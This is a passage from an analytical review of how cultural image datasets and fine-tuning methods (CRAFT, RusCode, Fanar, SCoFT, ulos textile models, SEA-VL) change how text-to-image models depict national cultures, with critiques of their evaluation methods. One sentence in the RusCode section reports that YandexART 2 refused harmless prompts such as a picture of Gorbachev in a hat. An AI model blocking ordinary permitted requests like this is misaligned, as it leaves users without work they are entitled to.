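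The comparison with Kandinsky 2.2 doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset, because the two models differ in much more than their cultural training. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a later technical report from the same developers, reports that version 2.2 had 4.8 billion weights and version 3.1 had 15.5 billion. Version 3.1 also had a different text encoder and used a second model to refine the image in the last steps. Any of these changes could have improved the Russian images.

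A proper test would compare Kandinsky 3.1 with and without the cultural training. The CRAFT paper makes that comparison with some sample pictures in an appendix, including pictures of the Soviet cartoon characters Gena the Crocodile and Cheburashka. Chosen samples can show that the training changed something, but not how often it helped. The dataset quite likely improved the model, but there's no good estimate of how much.

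Much of the same team then built a larger test, *RusCode* (Vasilev, Agafonova and colleagues, 2025), which divides Russian culture into 19 categories and 125 subcategories, with ten prompts for each subcategory. Thirteen people, including a cook, a car mechanic, a pharmacist and a linguist, wrote 2,500 prompts without using language models. Two experienced prompt writers then chose 1,250 of these and checked them for accuracy. Each prompt comes with a real photograph or picture so that people who don't know Russian culture can help judge the results.

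The test compared four models: Kandinsky 3.1, YandexART 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3. Forty-eight people who hadn't worked on the dataset each saw about 125 pairs of images and chose the image in each pair that matched the prompt better. The two Russian models won clearly. Four models make six possible pairings for each prompt, or 7,500 in total, but the raters made only about 6,000 judgements. That's enough to rank the models across all the prompts, but a ranking for a single category, such as food or holidays, is much less reliable.

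DALL·E 3 was about level with Kandinsky 3.1 on the 120 prompts in CRAFT but lost by a clear margin on the 1,250 in RusCode. The result seems to depend a lot on which prompts the researchers choose, and in both cases the researchers worked for the laboratory that makes Kandinsky.

Refusals affected the scores too. YandexART 2 blocked harmless prompts such as "Mikhail Gorbachev in a hat", and the researchers counted each refusal as a bad result. Midjourney v6 accepted only 974 of the 1,250 prompts, so the researchers compared it with Kandinsky 3.1 separately, and the two performed about equally well.

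In RusCode, Vasilev and colleagues attribute the lead of the two Russian models to Russian training data. They know that Kandinsky had such data and assume that YandexART 2 did too, because it mainly serves Russian users. The Midjourney result complicates this explanation. Midjourney's training data is unpublished, so the model may have been trained on many Russian images, but these probably came from a general collection. If so, a large enough general dataset can sometimes substitute for a national one.

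RusCode also tried CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The two Russian models scored lowest, by small margins, although the raters preferred them to Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3. The researchers attribute this to the model behind the score, which they say also has limited knowledge of Russian culture.

### What Sber did next

Sber used the same method to build a larger dataset. *Kandinsky 5.0* describes a collection of 768,555 images and 229,504 video scenes for Russian culture. People again selected the material and wrote the descriptions by hand in Russian. Proper names are now handled separately when the descriptions are translated into English. At the pace measured for CRAFT, writing the image captions alone would have taken about 58,000 hours.

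The developers now use these images both in pretraining, when the model learns from more than 500 million general images, and in later fine-tuning. Including them in pretraining lets the model keep seeing ordinary pictures while it learns the Russian ones. But the published ratings of the image model are based on general prompts, so they don't show whether the larger Russian dataset helped.

The developers also found that fine-tuning the whole model on 153,000 images hand-picked for general quality made it follow prompts less well and render text worse. They had better results when they divided the images into themes such as food, nature and architecture, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each theme, and averaged the copies' weights. They did this to make images look better, and they report no equivalent test for the Russian collection.

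Writing captions by hand is impractical for general images. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) uses machine captions for 50 million images, in Russian and English, each in four lengths. Writing just one caption per image by hand would take nearly four million hours. The captioning model, from the Qwen3 family, is also much newer than the one that failed in CRAFT. A current model may well recognize a kokoshnik, so there is less reason than before to write every caption by hand. Hand-written captions are probably still needed for things the captioning model can't name.

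### Qatar's automated dataset

Fanar is a set of Arabic-language AI systems that the Qatar Computing Research Institute develops for the Qatari government. For its first version, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (*Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Cascade, an image model that is relatively quick to train and run. They had found that neutral prompts mostly produced Western people, food and scenery, and that images of the Middle East often showed clothes and landmarks inaccurately.

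In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe the second version's much larger pipeline. They separate the problem of knowledge, such as what the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha looks like, from the problem of preference, meaning what the model draws when the prompt leaves something open, such as a person's clothes. They planned to solve the first with new images and the second partly by changing the prompts.

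The team began with a tree of concepts, from broad themes such as clothing or religious settings down to specific items, and used AI to help turn it into more than 23,000 search terms. Some terms came from Fanar users' prompts, and others from gaps in existing image collections or from a list of Arab and Islamic countries. Software then searched Google Images and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Limiting the number of images per search term kept popular subjects from crowding out rarer ones.

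This produced over two million images. Software removed those that were poor-quality, irrelevant, indecent or watermarked. The report gives the remainder as about 37% of the images, or about 480,000, but these figures don't agree. 37% of two million is 740,000, while 480,000 is at most 24%. The report doesn't explain the gap. Duplicates might account for some of it, since the team found that 25% of the images in its older collections were duplicates, but removing the same share here would still leave about 555,000.

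Models also generated the captions. A multimodal model first listed what was in each image, with separate entries for people, places, flags, and Islamic, "eastern" and "western" elements. A language model then turned this kind of information into about ten captions of different lengths per image. People working at the pace of CRAFT's writers would have needed 36,000 hours to write just one caption for each of the 480,000 images.

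Fanar partly addresses the missing names that ruined CRAFT's machine captions. Its software records each image's source website and the search term that found it, and passes such details to the captioning model along with the image. A model that doesn't recognise the Museum of Islamic Art can then take the name from the search term. But search engines also return the wrong pictures, and the caption may then state the wrong name as fact. The team describes the labelling as error-prone and looks for obvious contradictions, such as a city paired with the wrong country.

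Another step may work against the purpose of the dataset. The training images had to be square, so the team filled in the missing areas at the edges with a version of FLUX, the same model the dataset is supposed to correct. If FLUX can't reproduce what stands beside a mosque in Doha, it will fill the space with made-up scenery, and the fine-tuned model will then be trained on that scenery as if it were part of the photograph. The report doesn't measure how much of the dataset this affects.

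### Training Fanar's image model

The team considered several base models and chose FLUX.1-schnell because it produced good images quickly. They trained it with LoRA for 200,000 steps of four images each, or 800,000 images in total, so they used each picture less than twice on average. Even the lowest estimate for CRAFT's run is about 260 times larger.

The low number of repeats makes it less likely that the model memorised particular photographs. It also let the team train separate models on different parts of the data and compare more than 60 configurations, including two optimisers, Lion and AdamW (methods for calculating how far to adjust the weights at each step). Models trained with Lion learned the new images faster but gave less consistent results, so the team used AdamW for the final model.

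The developers also look for gaps after collecting the images. In one example, they listed the buildings that appeared most often in the Istanbul images and noticed that the Eyüp Sultan Mosque was missing. They could then write new search terms and collect pictures of it. Users' prompts and feedback are supposed to extend the tree of concepts in the same way, though parts of this process still need a person. CRAFT, by contrast, depended on its creators thinking of every entity in advance.

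Fanar translates users' Arabic prompts into English, because most of its captions are in English. It then rewrites the prompts to make them more specific and to apply cultural rules, including rules about modesty. The report's overview also mentions direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs where people or another model preferred one over the other. However, neither the image generation chapter nor the training system appendix describes any such pairs or how the team used them, so readers can't judge what this step contributed.

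### What Fanar's scores show

To evaluate the model, Abbas and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts about life in Qatar and the wider Arab and Islamic world. One describes two Qatari men playing backgammon, with a coffee pot on a small table beside them. Each model generated one image per prompt. Google's Gemini scored every image from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria, which the researchers combined into five groups. One group, cultural compliance, covers clothing and modesty, Islamic context and Arab culture more broadly.

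| Model | Overall | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Accuracy | Cultural compliance | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1.0 | 75.77 | 74.40 | 80.70 | 80.30 | 76.60 | 31.10 |
| FLUX.1-schnell (base model) | 78.32 | 72.70 | 90.50 | 80.70 | 78.90 | 30.80 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 84.08 | 83.52 | 93.24 | 87.82 | 78.59 | 49.85 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 92.56 | 96.94 | 95.87 | 94.92 | 85.15 | 79.35 |
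| Fanar 2.0 | 83.76 | 78.35 | 93.52 | 85.71 | 85.49 | 43.60 |

Unlike CRAFT, this test includes the base model without the cultural training. Cultural compliance rose from 78.90 to 85.49, and none of the other scores fell. This is better evidence that a national dataset can help, but there are several reasons not to credit the whole gain to the images.

The report doesn't make clear whether the team switched off Fanar's prompt rewriter for the test. If it was on, it may have caused some of the gain by adding the right clothes or setting to the prompt. The biggest improvement, 12.80 points, was surprisingly in the text that appears inside images. A dataset of Arab clothes, food and buildings wouldn't obviously teach a model to spell, so something more general than cultural knowledge probably changed as well.

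The team also used this benchmark to guide its choices of data and training settings. Some of the more than 60 configurations would score well partly by luck, and the team would tend to pick one of those, so the final score is likely to be a little too high. The other companies' models did not have this advantage. Testing on new prompts that were not used during development would avoid this bias.

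Fanar leads OpenAI's model in cultural compliance by only 0.34 points. The researchers had Gemini judge the images repeatedly and reported an error of less than 0.1, but that error only measures how much Gemini's scores vary when it judges the same images again. The result could also change if the models generated new images for the same prompts, or if the researchers had written a different set of 1,000 prompts.

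A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For each prompt, take Fanar's score minus OpenAI's, and call the standard deviation of these differences d. The uncertainty in the average difference over 1,000 prompts is then

standard error = d / √1000

A gap of 0.34 is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if it is at least about 1.96 times the standard error, which requires d to be below 5.5 points. On a 100-point scale, two models could easily differ by 15 points in either direction on a typical prompt, since one may get the clothes right and the other may not. If d is 15, the standard error is 0.47, which is larger than the gap.

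Adding more prompts wouldn't help if Gemini's judgements of Arab culture are biased. For example, it may score images higher for showing traditional dress even when the prompt doesn't call for it, and more prompts would only repeat that error. Fanar 2.0 and OpenAI's model are best treated as tied on this measure.

### Are general models making national fine-tunes unnecessary?

That tie is evidence against the idea that a country needs its own model to get good pictures of its culture. OpenAI's model matched Fanar on Fanar's own benchmark, as far as anyone knows without a special Arab dataset. It scored almost nine points higher overall and nearly 19 points higher on following the prompt. Someone in Doha who only wants the best picture would probably do better with OpenAI's model.

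But better general models don't always depict a particular culture better. Qwen scored almost six points higher than FLUX.1-schnell overall, but their cultural compliance scores were nearly the same. Fanar, which was built on FLUX.1-schnell, scored about seven points higher than Qwen on cultural compliance. Among these models, cultural training improved cultural compliance in a way that better general quality did not.

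Fanar's benchmark may also make general models look better than they are. Many of its prompts describe familiar scenes, such as a man praying in the desert at sunset, and the judge gives partial credit. No model, not even OpenAI's, passed the much stricter snake-boat checklist that Johnson and colleagues used. General models may therefore catch up on common clothes and landmarks much earlier than on objects that few people photograph or name online.

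Neither project ran the most useful experiment, which would be to fine-tune a strong current model on a national dataset and compare it with the same model before fine-tuning. Fanar made this comparison with FLUX.1-schnell, a small and fast model. A stronger model might improve less because it already depicts more of the culture accurately, or it might improve as much because the dataset contains things that were missing from its earlier training data. If the improvement is small, the money would be better spent on images of the objects that the strong model still gets wrong than on hundreds of thousands of images covering a whole culture.

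Besides better pictures, another reason to build a national model is independence. A government or company that runs its own model can decide which images the model won't produce, keep its users' prompts in the country, and continue using the model if a foreign supplier withdraws. Abbas and colleagues describe this independence as a central aim of Fanar. It's only partial for images, since the base model comes from the German company Black Forest Labs and the scores come from Google's Gemini.

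## How can a model learn a culture from a few hundred images?

Few cultures have a bank or a government willing to pay for hundreds of thousands of images, and many don't have that many online. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tried to use fewer than 200 images per country. They argued that cultures with little presence on the internet can't assemble datasets of millions of images, such as the one used to train Japanese Stable Diffusion, and that datasets of that size are too big to check for stereotypes. A small set chosen by people from the culture might be enough to correct a model that can already draw most things.

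SCoFT stands for self-contrastive fine-tuning. Much of the method is meant to prevent overfitting, the main danger of a small dataset.

### The CCUB dataset

The Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB) covers China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. The researchers used it mainly for training, despite its name. For each country, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 images, either links from a Google search or their own photographs, and wrote an English caption for each. The captions average ten words and tend to name what is important in the image, as in "a Korean couple in hanbok".

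Contributors worked through nine categories: architecture, cities, clothing, food and drink, nature, people and actions, religion and festivals, utensils and tools, and a combined category for dance, music and visual art. Each category had a traditional and a modern part, to reflect how cultures change. Other people then reviewed the results.

Liu and colleagues say the dataset has 150 to 200 images per country, but the supplement to *SCoFT* lists 189 for China, 162 for Korea, 148 for India, 140 for Nigeria and 134 for Mexico. With nine categories and two sides to each, each combination has about eight or nine images on average. Korea has 20 pictures of clothing and six of utensils and tools, and India has eight for religion and festivals.

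Eight pictures are too few to teach a model what each of India's festivals looks like. A dataset of a few hundred images can correct how the model depicts a few common things and perhaps shift the general look of a country's images, but most of the details have to come from what the base model already learned.

### Why small datasets cause copying

The ordinary diffusion loss measures how well a model predicts the noise added to its training images. A model that had memorised those images could score almost perfectly, so this loss rewards copying if training goes on long enough.

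Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, measured when copying starts. They trained image models with about 500 million weights on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. At first, the models got better at predicting noise in both the training images and images they had never seen. Then their performance on the two groups diverged, and copies began to appear in the output. The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones.

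The starting point moved in proportion to the size of the dataset:

steps before copying starts ≈ k × number of training images

Here k depends on the model and the training settings. If a model could train on 1,500 images for 10,000 steps before it started copying them, it could train on 150 images for only about 1,000 steps. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION, and *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports it too, for models trained on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces.

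The time needed to learn general patterns doesn't shrink with the dataset, at least in the simplified case that Favero and colleagues analysed mathematically. With few images, a model may start memorising them before it has learned much. Fine-tuning helps here because the base model has already done most of the learning. But *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that larger models start memorising sooner, so settings that prevent memorisation in an old, small model may not prevent it in a new, larger one.

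LoRA lowers the risk of memorisation by training fewer parameters, but doesn't eliminate it. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) compared four ways of fine-tuning models on microscope images, including LoRA and full fine-tuning. With ten images, all four tended to memorise the training set. With more images, full fine-tuning still struggled. Microscope images are very different from photographs of weddings and street food, so the exact image counts may not carry over.

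### How SCoFT discourages copying

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately for each country, using LoRA at rank 64. They trained each model for 3,000 steps, one image at a time, using each picture about 16 to 22 times. Fanar's developers used each picture less than twice.

The model overfitted when trained with the ordinary loss alone. Given the caption of one training photograph, "a woman is offering Chinese tea to another Chinese woman in cheongsam" (a fitted dress), it produced images very close to that photograph.

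Their remedy, the memorisation penalty, relies on dull captions. A captioning model called BLIP describes the same photograph in plain terms, such as "two girls sitting at a table, in China". The software predicts the noise in the photograph once with the detailed caption and once with each plain caption, and penalises the difference:

penalty = size of (prediction with detailed caption − average prediction with plain captions)

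The method keeps the prediction from the plain caption fixed and adjusts only the prediction from the detailed caption. Thousands of different pictures would fit the plain caption, so its prediction doesn't point to one particular photograph. Pulling the detailed caption's prediction towards it stops the model from using the detailed caption to retrieve a single memorized photograph.

If the penalty fell to zero, however, the words "cheongsam" and "offering tea" would make no difference to the image. Captions that leave out the names of things were useless to CRAFT's developers, and here they help only in moderation. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.3 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.7.

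### Comparing what the pictures show

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image. The ordinary loss compares the numbers in that version one by one, but a change in lighting can alter as many of them as a change from a Korean hanbok to a Japanese kimono. The perceptual loss is meant to give more weight to content.

To calculate the loss, the software adds noise to a training photograph, the model removes the noise over 20 steps, and the result is decoded into an ordinary picture. Another trained network turns this picture and the photograph into lists of visual features. The loss is the distance between the lists, written S(generated, photograph). Because the process starts from a noisy version of the photograph, the generated picture keeps the photograph's pose and layout, so the differences are more likely to be in the clothes, objects or style.

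Tracing the error back through all 20 steps would take too much memory, so the researchers traced it through only one. They tried the first step, the last step and a random step, and the first gave the best results on images outside the training set. They concluded that a model determines cultural content early, along with the large shapes, and visual polish later. That's plausible, but a comparison of three settings is weak evidence for it.

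### Using the base model's mistakes

The contrastive loss also uses bad examples, which the base model generates, so nobody has to collect them or describe what's wrong with them. If Stable Diffusion tends to draw a kimono when prompted for traditional Korean clothing, the fine-tuned model is trained to move away from those pictures.

A bad example is useful only if it resembles the good one in other respects. If the good example shows two people at a table and the bad one shows an empty street, the model could lower its loss by drawing more tables. To prevent this, the software makes a depth map of the training photograph, which estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera. An add-on called ControlNet makes the base model follow that map as it generates the bad example from the plain caption plus a phrase such as "in Korea". The bad example then has people of about the same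 size in the same positions, but their clothes come from the base model.

The software makes five bad examples for each photograph and discards any that look too much like it. The loss is

contrastive loss = max(S(generated, good) − λ × S(generated, bad) + m, 0)

where λ is the weight on the bad example and m is a margin. Liu and colleagues call S a similarity function, but the formula only works if S is a distance, with larger values for images that are less alike.

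With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, a generated image that is 0.5 away from the good example and 0.4 away from the bad one has a loss of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, and training pushes the model to change. If the distances are 0.35 and 0.6, the sum is −0.05, so the loss is 0 and training stops pushing. The generated image only has to be closer to the good example than to the bad one by the margin m, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the good example.

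The full method adds this loss to the other two with a weight of 0.1, and the perceptual comparison is part of it. The comparison is slow, so the software makes it only every tenth step. Training takes about two and a half hours per country on one Nvidia V100 chip, which a small research group could afford.

The method assumes that the base model's pictures are wrong, but some of them will be right. A good picture of a Korean kitchen may look unlike the kitchen in the photograph, so it would pass the filter and count as a bad example. The good examples are also all real photographs, while the bad ones all come from a 2022 image model, so a model could lower its loss partly by making pictures look more like photographs, without learning anything about Korea.

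### What the survey found

Liu and colleagues surveyed 51 people (though their breakdown by country adds up to only 50), each with at least five years' experience of the culture they judged, and collected 766 image comparisons. Each survey page showed a prompt and four images, one from the base model and three from versions fine-tuned on CCUB. Participants ranked the images from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on four questions. The table shows the average ranks.

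| Version | Matches description | Represents culture | Least stereotypical | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned, memorisation penalty | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Perceptual loss added | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Contrastive loss added (full method) | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Each addition improved the average rank on every question, and the gains in direct comparisons were moderate. Participants found the version with the memorisation penalty less offensive than the base model 63% of the time. The version with the perceptual loss added won 56% of comparisons with that one, and the version with the contrastive loss added won 62% against the version without it.

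The researchers also used an algorithm that estimates how reliable each participant is and produces a consensus ranking for each country. The rankings for four countries matched the order in the table. In India's ranking, the version without the contrastive loss came first and the full method second. This difference may be chance, since there were only ten Indian participants and a different algorithm gave India the same order as the other countries. It could also reflect a real disagreement, and the researchers acknowledge that the consensus algorithm can undervalue minority views.

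Some of the changes are visible in the published examples. For "Two people wearing traditional clothing, in Korea", the base model drew a kimono and the full method drew a hanbok. For a traditional Nigerian building, the base model drew a dirty, crumbling structure and the full method drew a town hall with a veranda in the Yoruba style. The fine-tuned models also tended to modernise scenes, which Liu and colleagues regard as reducing stereotypes, though a modern scene can still be stereotyped.

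### What the ranks leave open

Ranks only show which of four images people preferred. Whether all four Korean costumes are right or all four are wrong, one image still ranks first and another last. The improvement from 2.98 to 1.91 therefore shows that participants usually found the full method's images less stereotypical than the others on the page, but not how stereotypical they were. The supplement to *SCoFT* describes the result as a 75 to 80% reduction in perceived bias, which ranks can't establish.

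Judging by the averages, some participants may have seen little difference between the images. If everyone had used each rank once, the four average ranks in a column would add up to 10. They add up to between 9.74 and 9.89, probably because some people gave ties. The total is lowest for offensiveness, which would make sense if several of the images on a page offended nobody.

A bigger problem is that the four columns are so similar. Each version's averages on the four questions differ by at most 0.13. Matching a description and avoiding offence are different, so one would expect at least one version to do well on one and badly on the other. Participants may have formed a general opinion of each picture and used it to answer all four questions. Liu and colleagues say they deliberately made the questions "conceptually intertwined" so that one mistaken answer wouldn't distort the findings.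 The overlap makes an overall preference easier to detect, but it also makes it harder to tell stereotyping from general quality.

Participants were told to ignore distorted hands, faces and other glitches when they judged cultural representation and offensiveness, but not when they judged stereotyping. A distorted face is hard to ignore even when told to. The contrastive loss may also teach the model to make more realistic pictures, so better image quality could account for some of the improvement on every question.

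One way to check would be to show Korean participants images from the Korean model next to images from a model trained the same way on the Mexican photographs. Both models would have learned from real photographs, so a preference for the Korean model would be better evidence that it had learned something about Korea. The survey also didn't include a version trained with only the ordinary loss, so it can't show how much of the first improvement came from the dataset and how much from the memorisation penalty.

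### Copying, variety and distance from real photographs

Liu and colleagues tested the memorisation penalty separately, using ten prompts per country and 20 images per prompt. They used three networks to measure how similar the images were to the training photographs. They also measured how much images from the same prompt differed from one another.

| Measure | Ordinary loss only | With memorisation penalty |
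|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training image, CLIP | 0.912 | 0.897 |
| Similarity to training image, DINO | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Similarity to training image, DreamSim | 0.591 | 0.550 |
| Variety, training prompts | 0.302 | 0.356 |
| Variety, new prompts | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Match with new prompts, CLIPScore | 0.824 | 0.814 |

With the penalty, variety rose by almost a fifth on both sets of prompts, while similarity to the training images fell only a little. By these measures, a model with the penalty copied less after 3,000 steps than one without it did after 1,000.

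The researchers don't report how much the base model's images vary, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuned model's images still vary less. They also report average similarity, whereas Favero and colleagues counted near-exact copies. An average could hide a few exact copies among many new images.

Liu and colleagues compared whole sets of images using kernel inception distance (KID), which is lower when the visual features of generated images are closer to those of real ones. On CCUB test images, KID (multiplied by 1,000) fell from 30.4 for the base model to 19.6 for the full method. On MS COCO, a collection of general photographs, KID rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.8. CLIPScore fell from 0.813 to 0.799 even though people preferred the results, which the researchers attribute to biases that CLIP shares with Stable Diffusion.

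The results varied widely by country. India's KID fell from 40.0 to 18.3, the largest improvement of the five. Mexico's fell only from 25.8 to 24.4, and it was lower, at 22.5, before the researchers added the contrastive loss. Liu and colleagues report 150 test images per country, held out from training, but they list only 134 images in total for Mexico. Unless that list excludes the test images, some test images must also have been in the training set.

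### Training on pictures from stronger models

Jeong and colleagues later refined prompts instead of collecting images, partly because they considered datasets like CCUB too slow and expensive to build. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) automates the choice of images. It finds the pictures most informative about a topic by quizzing a model that reads images and text, and reports that LoRA training on these pictures gives more accurate and more stable results. The method may work less well for rare objects, since the quizzed model may not recognise them either.

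Liu and colleagues treated generated images as bad examples in SCoFT, but Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues used images generated by stronger models as good examples. They took 100 images per country from three commercial models and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them, using each image about 60 times.

They then applied only part of the change:

new weights = original weights + α × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

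If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, α = 0.7 gives 0.57. Changing α takes no further training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the images from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the culture, how exaggerated they were and how much out-of-place content they contained.

| Version | Fits the culture | Exaggerated | Doesn't belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.44 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 0.5 | 4.32 | 1.84 | 1.31 |
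| Fine-tuned, α = 0.7 | 4.56 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 1 | 4.49 | 2.39 | 1.26 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 2 | 1.38 | 4.61 | 4.00 |
| New activities, base model | 3.42 | 2.35 | 1.99 |
| New activities, α = 0.7 | 3.70 | 2.44 | 1.79 |

Stopping at 70% of the change made by full fine-tuning gave images that fitted the culture about as well and were less exaggerated. Someone with a dataset like CCUB could also try this easy correction.

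The last two rows matter most for what a model can learn from 100 images, because for these the researchers kept ten activities per country out of the training. The improvement in cultural fit shrank from 1.12 points to 0.28, and exaggeration didn't fall at all. Most of the gain in the main test therefore came from activities the model had seen in training. A little of what it learned carried over to other parts of the same culture.

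The researchers also trained a version on real photographs, but people from ten countries preferred the one trained on generated images in 62.1% of comparisons. This result may not count against hand-collected data, because the researchers note that web searches can return irrelevant pictures, and they didn't test CCUB. The quality of the generated images also mattered. Adding pictures from three open models to the training set lowered the score for cultural fit from 4.56 to 4.26.

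Generated images are useful only for subjects the stronger models draw correctly. They may be enough for a wedding in Mexico. But the models draw the Chundan Vallam, Kerala's snake boat, incorrectly. Training on those pictures would teach the same mistakes, so someone still has to photograph objects like this.

Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues tried to adapt the model to a country without any images of it. They combined the weight changes from 15 other countries, giving more influence to countries with similar written descriptions of dress, objects, activities and settings. People from 11 countries gave the results an average rank of 1.72 out of 3, compared with 2.08 for the base model. Combining the changes without weighting them by similarity made the images worse than the base model's.

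### A narrower task: ulos textiles

A model can learn more from a few hundred images when they all show the same kind of thing. Ulos is a handwoven cloth of the Batak people in North Sumatra, Indonesia, with repeating geometric motifs that carry meanings in ceremonies such as weddings and funerals. A team at Institut Teknologi Del has fine-tuned image models to produce new motifs for weavers. Unlike CCUB's task, this one requires designs that are new but still recognisably ulos.

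*AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (Simanjuntak, Purba and colleagues, July 2026), the group's first study with these models, started with 88 motif fragments. The researchers added rotated, flipped, brighter and darker versions to bring the total to 299. This gives the model more pictures but no new motifs, and some of the changes may do harm. For example, they rotated fragments by up to 30 degrees, although ulos patterns normally run horizontally.

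The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Protogen x3.4 on the same images. They compared the results with real motifs using Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure similar to KID for which lower is also better. After 50 passes through the data, Protogen scored about 21 and Stable Diffusion about 220. But Protogen started at about 78, already closer to real ulos than Stable Diffusion was after training, so the choice of base model made more difference than the training. The researchers suggest that Protogen did better because it had learned from stylised illustrations.

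With so few motifs, a low FID doesn't necessarily mean the model is good, because copies of the training images would also score well. The team's training formula even penalises distance from the nearest training motif, which is nearly the opposite of SCoFT's memorisation penalty. In the setting they judged best, the inception score, a rough measure of clarity and variety, was 1.13, just above the minimum of 1. Some lack of variety was expected because each test started from an existing motif. But the study doesn't report how many outputs were copies, which is an important omission for a tool meant to invent designs.

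Three weavers looked at the results, and their comments are more informative than the scores. They thought that some of Protogen's motifs kept to ulos conventions and could be woven. They criticised several from Stable Diffusion for broken symmetry and for vertical patterns, which would need extra warp spacers on the loom. The researchers describe these motifs as "technically unweavable". The prompts may be partly to blame, because two of the three standard ones asked for a "symmetrical vertical layout". In a separate survey of 30 members of the public, 20, 28 and 29 preferred Protogen in the three tests.

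In September, Simanjuntak, Sianipar and colleagues (2026) used a newer base model and more data in *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL*. They started with 237 images, removed poor ones to leave 125, and expanded these to 431 by rotating and flipping them. Seven of the 125 served as test motifs. The team describes all 125 as the basis of the training set, so the model may have been trained on the test motifs.

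They also tried four ways of guiding the model: a prompt, a reference image, a machine-written description and a map of the motif's shapes. Using all four gave the worst FID, about 330. A prompt, a reference image and a map gave about 270. Replacing the map with the written description gave about 280 but kept more of the original structure, and the team considered this combination the best balance. FID is unreliable when based on so few real images, so small differences, such as 270 versus 280, mean little.

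Nine weavers with two to 40 years of experience then rated the motifs, as did 30 members of the public, most of whom knew ulos well. The weavers' average scores for how authentic the patterns were and whether the cloth could be woven ranged from about 3.5 for altered shapes to almost 4.5 for dense, complicated motifs. Both groups' ratings were significantly above 3, the neutral midpoint (p = 0.007 for the weavers and p < 0.001 for the public).

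A p-value of 0.007 is about what this test gives when all nine raters score above 3, so the weavers probably agreed that the motifs were better than neutral. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning helped, because the study reports no ratings for the base model. It also doesn't show that the motifs are as good as real ones, because nobody rated woven ulos for comparison. People may also be generous when researchers ask them about a new tool for their own craft.

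The separate questions have the same problem as those in the SCoFT survey. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions rise and fall together, was 0.991 out of 1 for both groups. The researchers present this as a sign of reliability, but it also suggests that someone who liked a motif gave it high marks for everything, including its colours and whether it could be woven. A harder test would be to mix generated motifs with unfamiliar woven ones and ask the weavers which they would accept for a wedding.

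## What changes when communities assemble the images themselves?

If even strong models draw the Chundan Vallam wrong, someone who knows the boat has to supply the pictures. But contributors can have very different amounts of control over a dataset. They may supply images for categories that researchers have already chosen, as CCUB's contributors did. They may write captions or check whether other people's pictures are right. Or they may choose the categories themselves, and so decide what the dataset is about.

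Choosing the categories matters because a category that nobody lists gets no pictures, however carefully people fill the others. CCUB, for example, had a category for utensils and tools but none for school or paid work, although "people and actions" could have covered either.

### Volunteers, crawling and generation in Southeast Asia

*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of building SEA-VL, a dataset of images from the 11 countries of Southeast Asia.

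Volunteers were asked for photographs they had taken themselves, with captions in English and in their native language. At least two other people checked each photograph's quality, caption and relevance to the region. In 85 days, volunteers sent in about 10,000 photographs, of which 8,018 passed.

Second, they filtered images that other projects had already found on the web. Software compared each image with a reference set of pictures from the region:

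score = average similarity between the image and all the reference images

It kept images that scored at least 0.545. From about 1.3 billion images in LAION and another web collection, COYO, this left 1.72 million, or about 1.28 million after the software removed near-duplicates. (One passage in the paper gives 495,000 crawled images instead, without explaining the difference.)

Third, the researchers used four open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, to generate pictures of named dishes, landmarks and traditions. Reviewers scored these from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (correct). No model reached an average of 1.5 in any category, so the researchers left the generated images out.

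| Route | Time | Images kept | Relevance or correctness | Caption quality, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 85 days | 8,018 | At least 89% relevant | 2.94 |
| Crawling | 4 days | About 1.28 million | About 85% relevant | 2.42 |
| Generation | Not given | None | Below 1.5 out of 3 | Not given |

The crawler collected about 3,400 times as many images per day as the volunteers, apparently with little loss of relevance. The researchers therefore recommend crawling for large training sets and volunteers for smaller, high-quality sets, such as those used for testing.

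But the 85% relevance figure is probably a little too high, because it comes from samples of three web collections, and only one, COYO, was also a source for the full crawl. In the COYO samples, 82% and 78% of the images in the two highest-scoring groups were relevant, and the paper's overview of datasets uses 80%. At 80%, about 250,000 of the 1.28 million images would be irrelevant.

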